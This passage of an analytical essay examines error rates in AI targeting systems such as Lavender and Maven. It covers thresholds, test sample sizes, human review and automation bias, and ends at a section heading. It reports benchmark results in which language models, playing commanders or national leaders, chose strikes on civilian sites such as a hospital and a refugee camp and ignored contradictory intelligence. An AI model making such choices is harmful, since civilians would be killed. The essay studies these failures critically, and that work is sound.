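The manual check on Lavender could only estimate precision, because the checkers sampled only people whom Lavender had marked. News reports usually describe the result as accuracy. Ynetnews, for example, reports "a 90% accuracy rate". Applied to the 37,000 people on the list at its peak, a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 wrongly marked people. The earlier doubts about the threshold and the checkers' definition of a militant apply to that number too. A broader definition also raises the base rate, which makes high measured precision easier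 to reach.

The officers gave no false positive rate. If the figure of 3,700 false positives is right, the rate was about 0.16 percent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million non-militants. This sounds far better than 10 percent, but it describes the same mistakes. The rate also depends on who is included in the searched population. Small children were unlikely to get a high score, so including them lowers the rate without protecting anyone. If only adult men are included, perhaps a quarter of the population, the rate is about 0.7 percent.

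Recall is unknown too, because the checkers did not look for militants the system had missed. The IDF says only that Hamas has "tens of thousands of militants". If Lavender correctly marked 33,300 militants, its recall would be 95 percent for a force of 35,000 but only two thirds for a force of 50,000.

The number of marked people the army attacked is also unknown. B., the senior officer who spoke to Abraham, said "We took out thousands of people", and another officer said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, but that total includes all kinds of targets, such as buildings. The 3,700 is not a death toll, because some of those people may never have been attacked, and attacks on others also killed their families. Abraham's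 sources said the army bombed a house on several occasions when the marked man was not inside, an error that the 10 percent does not include.

Even the figure of 37,000 has changed in retelling. B. gave it as a peak, but Andersin writes that Lavender generated "at least" that many recommendations in the first six weeks, while cautioning that the reporting is difficult to verify. The army's explanation of Lavender contains no error rate.

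Another officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically." Even if you did not know that the machine was right about someone, the officer said, "you know that statistically it's fine." This reasoning applies the average error rate for a whole list to one person on it. The risk of a mistake is usually much higher for people whose scores barely reach the threshold than for people whose scores are far above it.

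### Why a lower threshold makes the list worse

Lowering the threshold adds people to the list and removes no one, so recall cannot fall. But if people with higher scores are more likely to be fighters, the people added are less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. The following table shows this for the hypothetical million people with 30,000 fighters, using invented scores from 1 to 100. The threshold of 70 corresponds to the original system.

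| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Precision | Fighters among those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 970 | 94% | – |
| 80 | 21,000 | 3,880 | 84% | 67% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 51% |
| 60 | 28,500 | 29,100 | 49% | 7% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to lower the threshold. Lowering it from 70 to 60 reduces the precision of the whole list from 74 to 49 percent, but only 7 percent of the 20,900 people added are fighters. That share is low because the system has already marked most of the fighters at 70, leaving only 3,000 among more than 960,000 other people.

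B. explained why the army sometimes lowered Lavender's threshold: "We finished [killing] our targets very quickly." The system's precision was probably lower for the people added at the lower threshold than for those flagged at the earlier one.

A high threshold makes the system miss more real targets. In Wolf's example, a man who shows every feature in the militant profile has a 99 percent probability of being a target, but half of the real targets lack at least one feature, and the system misses all of them. Some militants don't change phones often, and others never joined the WhatsApp group. Wolf argues that commanders have to estimate both kinds of error and weigh them against each other. RUSI considers the threshold arguably the most important point for human involvement, and warns that a low one could lead to an "effectively indiscriminate campaign".

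Commanders can weigh the two types of error only if someone has measured both at several thresholds. A single figure such as "90 percent accurate" describes performance at one threshold, and an officer who then lowers the threshold may be using one that nobody has tested.

### Rate and number of errors

A lower error rate can still mean more errors if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10 percent hit the wrong target. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 5 percent and lets it carry out 1,000 strikes in the same time. The number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50. To keep it at 10, the army would have to reduce the error rate to 1 percent. In general, if the number of strikes rises by a factor of *k*, the error rate has to fall to 1/*k* of its old value to keep the number of wrong strikes the same.

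Speed is one of the main reasons to use AI decision support in targeting. CSIS believes that Maven let US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as they could have without it. If so, the error rate would have had to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes the same. No public figures show whether it fell.

The army in the example can reply that it also hit 950 real targets instead of 90. If those 860 extra hits shorten the war, or replace shelling that would have killed more civilians, the campaign might be less deadly despite the 40 extra mistakes. That argument needs evidence about the whole campaign, which the software's error rate does not provide.

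Anyone who claims that AI reduces civilian harm should therefore specify whether they mean harm per strike or total harm. OPB reports that the Israeli military says the Gospel, its system for suggesting buildings and other objects as targets, helps it identify targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Casualties per strike could fall while total casualties rise if the number of strikes grows fast enough. At the volume OPB reports, each percentage point of error would mean at least 220 wrong targets in about ten weeks.

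## How testing establishes an error rate

An error rate for a targeting system is always an estimate. Nobody can check every vehicle or person the system will process, so testers run it on a sample, count the mistakes and infer the rate for everything else. The estimate can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative, mislabelled or too small.

### What a test must contain

The test examples have to be independent of the ones the developer used to build the model. Neighbouring frames of a drone video are nearly identical, so a developer who sorts frames at random into training and test sets will test the model on scenes that nearly match its training data. Splitting the footage by flight or location prevents this. Testing many versions of a model on the same images and keeping the best scorer can also inflate the measured accuracy. If a developer tries 50 versions of a detector on the same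 1,000 images and every version is really 90 percent accurate, the best of them may still score about 92 percent by luck.

Testers can protect against both problems by using examples that developers never see. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets US rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions, requires an "independent test dataset" that shares no examples with the developer's data. Testers must withhold it from the developer, include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and add to it over time. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports a similar civilian method: NIST, the US standards agency, will grade models in some areas with exclusive data.

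Test labels need more care than training labels, because wrong test labels limit how low an error rate the test can show. Experts can recheck every case where the model and the label disagree, but they will miss cases where both are wrong in the same way, as with the civil defence workers in Lavender's training data.

Test conditions should match those in which an army will use the system, including the weather, the sensors and the civilians nearby. Testers should also report results separately for important conditions, such as snow or vehicles with protected emblems.

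### How many cases are enough

The officers who described the manual check on Lavender said that it covered several hundred people. If it covered 300 and the checkers found 30 of them wrongly marked, the measured error rate is 10 percent. Luck in drawing the sample makes that figure uncertain by an amount that depends on the error rate *p* and the sample size *n*:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.017

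The 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 7 to 13 percent. If the checkers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a list of 37,000 people, this interval corresponds to about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong entries. Halving its width would take four times as many checks, or 1,200. The interval accounts only for chance in which entries were sampled, so it would be no wider if the checkers had used a bad definition of "militant".

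A test with no errors needs a different calculation, because the formula above would give a standard error of zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run is the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests without an error, a system's true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half that limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. Testers who want to allow one error need about 4,700 tests to show the same limit.

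The 3,000 cases must all be non-targets to bound the false positive rate, and all real targets to bound the share of missed targets. In the earlier example of a million people of whom 3 percent are fighters, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 90 fighters. If the system finds 81 of them, its recall could be anywhere from about 84 to 96 percent.

Testing each combination of conditions separately requires many more labelled cases. Four types of weather, three sensors and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, which would need 180,000 cases at 3,000 each. Few programmes could label that many, so testers have to choose the combinations in which mistakes are most likely or would do the most harm.

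### Errors that occur together

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue of military data. If a detector mistakes a rock for a launcher in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. For cases that come in groups of *m*,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the whole group is right or wrong together. Take 3,000 images from 100 flights, 30 from each, with a ρ of 0.5. They are worth about 194 independent images, so a test without errors supports an upper bound of roughly 1.5 percent, fifteen times the bound that the 3,000 images seemed to support.

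The Lavender check would have the same problem if the 300 people came from 30 batches of ten, with the people in each batch marked for similar reasons. With a ρ of 0.3, the interval would widen from 7–13 percent to about 3.5–16.5 percent. Drawing people at random from the whole list avoids this, and the officers did describe a random sample. But the resulting interval applies only to the list that was sampled. If a new data source makes the system mark hundreds of taxi drivers at once, the old interval won't account for them.

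An average error rate of 1 percent could mean one mistake in every hundred cases each day. It could also mean 99 days without a mistake and one day on which every case is wrong, perhaps because of a faulty update. A test that covers 50 of those 100 days has an even chance of missing the day with the errors.

### From detectors to language models

A detector has one task and a fixed list of possible answers, so a tester can compare each answer with a label and count the errors. An officer can type any request into a language model in a targeting platform, such as for a summary of 40 reports, a ranked list of radar sites or the reasons against a strike. Rewording the request can change the answer, and so can repeating it, since most language models generate text partly at random.

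It is also unclear what to count. If an answer contains 20 statements and one is false, the error rate is 5 percent when counting statements and 100 percent when counting answers. An omission, such as failing to warn that a report is old, may not count as a false statement. Asking the same question 3,000 times shows only how consistently the model handles that question, so it doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests.

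Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems by fixing the answers in advance. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. The best models answered about 95 percent correctly. With 519 questions, those scores are uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top models means little. Some questions have no bearing on targeting, including one about an admiral's financial disclosure form. The test measures whether a model can recognise a rule when asked about it, but an officer may ask for a list of missile batteries without mentioning hospitals, and the model then has to raise the subject itself.

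### The "Red Lines" benchmark

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models choose without being asked about the law. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries in an air conflict. Over 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. After each turn, a separate prompt was used to summarise events for the next turn.

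The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each ran 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |

The percentages are the share of simulations in which at least one of six countries chose at least one civilian target, not the share of target choices that were unlawful. A simulation allows up to 252 choices. If the countries used all of them, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a civilian target each time would do so at least once in about 22 percent of simulations. Under the same assumption, Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of choices, and Gemini's 0.90 about 0.4 percent.

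Errors also occurred together. Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes in 30 simulations, but all of them happened in five simulations. If the strikes had been independent, they would have affected more than half of the simulations. After a country in the simulation had attacked civilians, more such attacks apparently became likely. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Those figures are based on rough values that Drinkall assigned to each target type from three historical cases.

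With only 30 simulations per model, Gemini's 17 percent could reflect a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 34 percent, and Llama's 67 percent a true rate from about 49 to 81 percent. The difference between those two models is statistically convincing, but the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o is not. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their menu were strikes. The study had no human comparison, and the models played national leaders, whereas a model in a decision support system advises an officer. The benchmark is good evidence that these models would sometimes choose civilian targets without being asked to, but it gives no usable estimate of how often a military system would recommend one.

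### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later versions have since succeeded these too. Each model acted as a commander and wrote a plan for each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names removed. Three experts in military law had turned the relevant rules into checklists.

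Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0 percent of the legal constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied with 31 to 38.5 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. These rates have a different denominator from the "Red Lines" percentages, so the two can't be compared to determine whether models have improved.

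The grading is the weak point. Three language models, all among the nine under test, applied the checklists and decided by majority vote. When Li and colleagues compared these judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, two judges each agreed with the experts on 25 and the third agreed on 23. Their error rates of 7 to 15 percent are about as large as the 8 percent violation rate they measured for Claude. A majority vote should be somewhat more accurate than a single judge, unless the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

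The results with conflicting intelligence matter more for targeting. When the testers replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. An officer who expects software to flag inconsistent intelligence, as some Central Command staff reportedly expected of Maven, would be relying on the ability that failed in this test. Asking models to reason step by step improved legal compliance by only about four percentage points on average.

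*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. It measures escalation, so it gives no error rate for targeting, but it shows how much a result can depend on the simulation's rules. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because a random "accident" rule had raised its chosen level of force. Anyone counting only outcomes would have attributed both wars to the model's own choices.

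### US testing rules

The United States has separate rules for autonomous weapons and for software that finds targets, as Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The testing manual applies to both kinds of system.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Testing of the weapon; senior review of autonomous weapons before development and before fielding |
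| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | Other national security AI, apparently including software that identifies targets | Impact assessments and testing for "high-impact" uses |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but not generative AI | Withheld test data, measures such as precision and recall, monitoring after fielding |

The 2012 version of the directive required testing to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks. Since 2023, tests need only "provide sufficient confidence", and Toh and Ayoub note that the directive doesn't specify how to meet this standard. The directive sets neither an upper bound on the error rate nor a number of test cases. The manual leaves performance targets to each programme.

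Under Memorandum 25, software that classifies someone as a terrorist is a high-impact use, which seems to cover a system like Skynet. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the required safeguards if they would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver lasts a year and can be renewed without limit. No outside body checks compliance.

The manual has the strictest requirements of the three, but as issued it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. It therefore appears to cover Maven's detectors but not the language model that commanders can use to list and rank targets.

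More recent policy favours speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive testing requirements that are not in a statute. That probably includes much of the manual. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day goal and called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but assigned no office or money to check that it is.

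### Accreditation and testing staff

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces Maven's vision models and also accredits models of this type. In 2024 it launched a pilot scheme to assess how programmes develop and test their models. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, and accredited models are "considered vetted for operational use".

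Testers can run a detector on many thousands of images in ninety days, and a common standard lets buyers compare suppliers. But an officer in a new region can't determine how precise the model will be there from accreditation based on an earlier test.

The Pentagon has fewer people to do the testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub report that the office oversees 268 systems and argue that the cuts will make it harder to verify vendors' claims. A separate team, the Responsible AI division, is supposed to promote testing and monitoring across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*,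 an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, lists 378 reported uses of AI in the department in February 2026. A team of three can't closely examine that many uses, though staff numbers don't show how many faulty systems went undetected.

### Monitoring after fielding

A test result applies only to the model version and conditions tested, and both can change. Li and colleagues found that compressing a small model to run faster reduced its legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent. An officer might see the same model name before and after such a change.

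The manual requires a plan for monitoring systems in use and calls on testers to support quick detection of data drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time. Software can look for drift without any labels, for example by tracking the share of snowy images or the average score. These checks can raise an alarm within hours, but they can't measure how many answers have become wrong. The manual also calls for support for automated alerts and a return to an earlier version if problems appear.

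To measure the error rate of a system in use, people have to check a sample of its results. Suppose a system normally marks the wrong target 5 percent of the time, and reviewers check 100 marked targets each week and raise an alarm if 10 or more are wrong. If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, they have about a 55 percent chance of noticing in the first week. If it stays at 5 percent, they will raise a false alarm about once every 35 weeks. At 2,400 marked targets a week, the average pace of US strikes in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the doubling would add 120 wrong targets each week.

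These checks need better evidence than the system had, which reviewers may not have for people with high risk scores.

### Test first or field first

Tests can miss what happens in a war, which is a good argument for fielding software quickly and updating it often. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns (2025) that technical scores may not match performance in operations. Maven's detectors did badly in Ukraine until developers retrained them on images from that war, and soldiers who used the software helped find its faults. Until a better model is approved, soldiers have to use an older one or none. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want the Pentagon to build up its capacity for testing, think many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

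The argument for testing first is that errors developers discover only in the field can harm people near a wrongly chosen target. Toh and Ayoub cite Anduril, a maker of military drones and software. After crashes in army and air force tests and a failed naval exercise with drone boats, the company stressed the value of finding "issues in controlled settings rather than in the field". Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers may learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. Setting deadlines does not guarantee speed, as the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

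Developers can correct a system in the field only if someone notices its errors. An analyst who checks the image can see that a detector has marked a rock. When a system gives a civilian a high score and an army kills him, the records may still list him as a militant, so the developers may never learn of the error. Fast fielding is therefore easier to defend for detectors whose output an analyst checks against the image than for systems that score people.

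Most of the time in a test goes into collecting and labelling examples. A computer can run a detector on 3,000 images in minutes. If testers keep a large withheld set of labelled examples ready and refresh it regularly, they can test every update of a detector well within 30 days. They can also run a new model alongside the old one on live data for a few weeks while officers see only the old model's output. This tests the new model in real conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes, but someone has to work out which model was right each time the two disagree.

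## Human review and the errors that remain

Tests measure how often a system's recommendations are wrong. In decision support, a wrong recommendation does no harm until a person approves it, so reviewers have a chance to stop it. Residual error is the error that remains after every check, including human review.

### What review removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. That leaves 855 right and 50 wrong, so 5.5 percent of the 905 approved targets are wrong.

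Now suppose the reviewer sees only the same faulty records the system used. If a record lists a school as a naval facility, the recommendation to target it will look sound. The reviewer catches none of the 100 wrong recommendations but still rejects 45 correct ones for other reasons. Of the 955 approved targets, 100 are wrong, so the review has raised the error rate slightly, from 10 percent to 10.5 percent.

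In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects,

residual error rate = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones. If 10 percent of the recommendations on a list are wrong, a reviewer who rejects a tenth of the list at random will, on average, leave the error rate at 10 percent. The number of recommendations that an army's staff reject therefore does not show that they catch mistakes.

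Adding reviewers helps only if they can see different things. In this table, every reviewer rejects 5 percent of the right recommendations that reach them:

| Review | Approved | Wrong | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches half of the errors | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| One reviewer with the same faulty record | 955 | 100 | 10.5% |
| Three reviewers, each catching half of the errors that reach them | 784 | 12.5 | 1.6% |
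| Three reviewers with the same faulty record | 872 | 100 | 11.5% |

Real target lists contain a mixture of errors. If 40 of the 100 mistakes come from a record that everyone relies on and the other 60 are visible in an image, three reviewers will leave about 48 uncaught. Adding more reviewers who use the same record will not bring that number below 40.

### Following bad advice

Reviewers may also fail to use the evidence they have because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This bias can lead them to act on a wrong output or to overlook a danger because the system raised no alert.

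*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people follow a machine that gives random advice. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials they saw eight images, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Every image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the instructions reminded them that errors could kill children.

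In the first experiment, 135 participants interacted with either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the trials where the robot disagreed. Since the robot's answers were random, it would have been right in about 28 percent of those disagreements. In a second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, participants reversed their answers in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people reversed 67.9 percent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent for a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

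The robot's agreement also misled participants, making them about 16 percentage points more confident even though it contained no information. An officer who treats a matching machine output as confirmation could make the same mistake.

A more recent experiment gives a less alarming result for people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their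 answer.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rates include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

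These percentages aren't directly comparable with Holbrook's because they include trials in which the wrong advice matched a participant's own mistake, so there was no right answer to abandon. Still, the contrast fits the plausible explanation that people rely on a machine most when they can't check it. Participants identifying aircraft could compare them with a guide, whereas the drone operators had only their memory of a symbol. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern within their first experiment. Participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out 66 percent confident on average, and those who changed it had started out 49 percent confident.

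West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain their better results, but the experiment did not test this. The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" (8.5 percent) than when its testing was described as unfinished (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. An accreditation that does not cover the conditions an officer faces could mislead an officer with the same habit.

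Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut the error rate in the earlier example from 10 to 2 percent, but reviewers who have grown used to correct answers now catch one mistake in ten instead of half. Then 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations get through, which is far fewer than the 50 in the earlier example but nearly twice the 10 that a planner would expect by assuming reviewers still catch half. Operators who keep deferring to AI may also lose the expertise and confidence they need to question it, according to Just Security.

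### Refusing good advice

People also reject correct machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Letting a reviewer overrule the software can therefore cause civilian deaths as well as prevent them. Rejecting a correctly identified target is also dangerous, because a launcher that an analyst dismisses can still fire.

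It is unclear how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. They describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals seem to include every easy trial with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easy trials with advice, and they report 516. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those, so the 229 "refusals" by cadets would mean that they rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe of people who had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. Most of the 229 were probably trials in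 which a cadet kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to model how armed forces identify targets. Analysts in a targeting cell usually have several sources, colleagues to consult and more than ten seconds. They also know the region and the equipment. All of this should help them catch mistakes that the participants missed.

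Other differences point the opposite way. The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, while a system that is wrong one time in ten, or one in a hundred, gives reviewers less reason to stay alert. Participants had no superior demanding more targets, and none were twelve hours into a shift. Neither experiment tested whether people miss something the system should have flagged, such as an ambulance that a detector has treated as background.

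The cadets were also volunteers from an introductory course, where 45 percent of those invited took part, and they had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. So far, the laboratory results show that automation bias can be strong and varies between groups, but they don't provide a value of *c* for a real targeting cell.

### What a reviewer needs

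Reviewers need independent information, enough time, the authority to refuse and feedback on past mistakes. The other three achieve little without independent information, because even a careful officer with a whole day to study a false record will believe it with nothing to check it against.

Three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help with a score based on phone records, since someone would have to find a witness, a document or an image. But a non-AI source need not be independent of the AI's recommendation. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated entry for the school in Minab was a non-AI source, and checking Maven's list against it would have confirmed the error. A better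 rule would require evidence that did not contribute to the recommendation, along with its collection date.

The bill would also make lethal use of AI-enabled weapons subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", with an exception for missile defence. A hurried approval might satisfy that wording. Putting the rule in a statute would at least make it harder to remove. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a warning that Pentagon directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive branch without Congress's approval.

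A reviewer has authority if they can stop a strike without being punished and the commander has to answer their objection. Otherwise commanders can bypass a warning, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. Formal rules can also weaken a reviewer's authority. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even if no individual has automation bias. The general approval for Lavender's lists, as the officers described it, was such a procedure.

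Specialists in civilian harm can raise objections that a targeting cell has little incentive to look for. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme to reduce civilian harm, despite a legal duty to maintain it. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, recounts that he asked Admiral Cooper whether he would restore the lost staff at Central Command if investigators found an error in the targeting process. Restoring reviewers at that point would protect only people in later strikes.

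Feedback lets reviewers learn which recommendations to doubt. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and they kept trusting random answers. Military reviewers can lack similar feedback, since the US military could not tell whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment that would require an unclassified report on false positives, false negatives and their effects on operations. Such a report would help Congress, but reviewers need the same information about each case within days.

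### Pace and the armed forces' reply

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was probably the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses listed there came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, universities and research institutes, and none represented the Pentagon.

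The pace of strikes alone does not prove the witnesses right. Strikes averaged one every 86 seconds on the first day of the war with Iran, but reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target because many people can review targets at once. Twenty people working for 24 hours have 480 hours between them, or almost half an hour for each of 1,000 targets. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets would be much stronger evidence of haste, but Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong.

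The concern is much harder to dismiss at the pace the US Army is aiming for, which is 1,000 decisions an hour. Reviewing each decision for half an hour would take 500 people instead of a cell of 20, and much of the saving in staff that makes Maven attractive would disappear.

Armed forces reply that trained people review the software's output before a strike. Cooper has repeated that humans make the final decision on targets, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*. Israel's army says much the same, and both armed forces have military lawyers who advise on strikes. Human review is a serious answer to the fear that software kills without anyone's approval. A trained analyst can reject a rock that a detector has marked as a launcher, and a lawyer can stop an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm.

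Legal advice is weaker protection against misidentified targets, because a lawyer applies the law to the facts in the file. If the file describes a school as a naval facility, the lawyer may give correct advice about a naval facility, and the commander who reads that advice may rely on the same wrong description. Several people can review the target this way without anyone checking what the building is.

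The system's error rate matters even when a person makes the final decision, although some defenders of decision support argue that it hardly does. They are right that the errors left after review matter more to civilians than the errors in the draft list. If reviewers caught every mistake, a poor system would waste their time but cause no wrong strikes. But the worse the system is, the better the reviewers have to be. Suppose they reject 5 percent of the correct targets, and only 1 percent of the targets they approve can be wrong. They must then catch 91 percent of the mistakes if the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 53 percent if it is wrong 2 percent of the time. Review also does nothing about real targets that the system never puts on the list.

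Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI systems, doubts that people double-checking an AI will catch every mistake. "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she says in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. The armed forces' statements omit the share of wrong recommendations that their reviewers catch, which would show how far she is right. An army could measure this share in exercises by adding known mistakes to target lists, some visible in the images and others hidden in old records. The reviewers would need to have their normal workload and not know which lists contained the mistakes, since people look harder when they expect a test.

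## Whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people

People who choose targets without AI make mistakes too, so even a system with a worrying error rate could be an improvement. The argument for using it has three steps:

1. People misidentify targets.
2. Teams that use AI misidentify them less often than teams that don't.
3. Using AI therefore spares civilians.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step, but very little supports the second. The third follows only if the army doesn't also use the software to attack more often or under looser rules.

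The Israeli army told The Washington Post, for an investigation published in late 2024, that its AI systems had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It argues that the better an army can combine information, the more accurate its decisions become. Some scholars think the law may require armed forces to try to improve their decisions in this way. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the view that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians includes efforts to inform attack planners better with technology such as AI.

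### How often people misidentify targets

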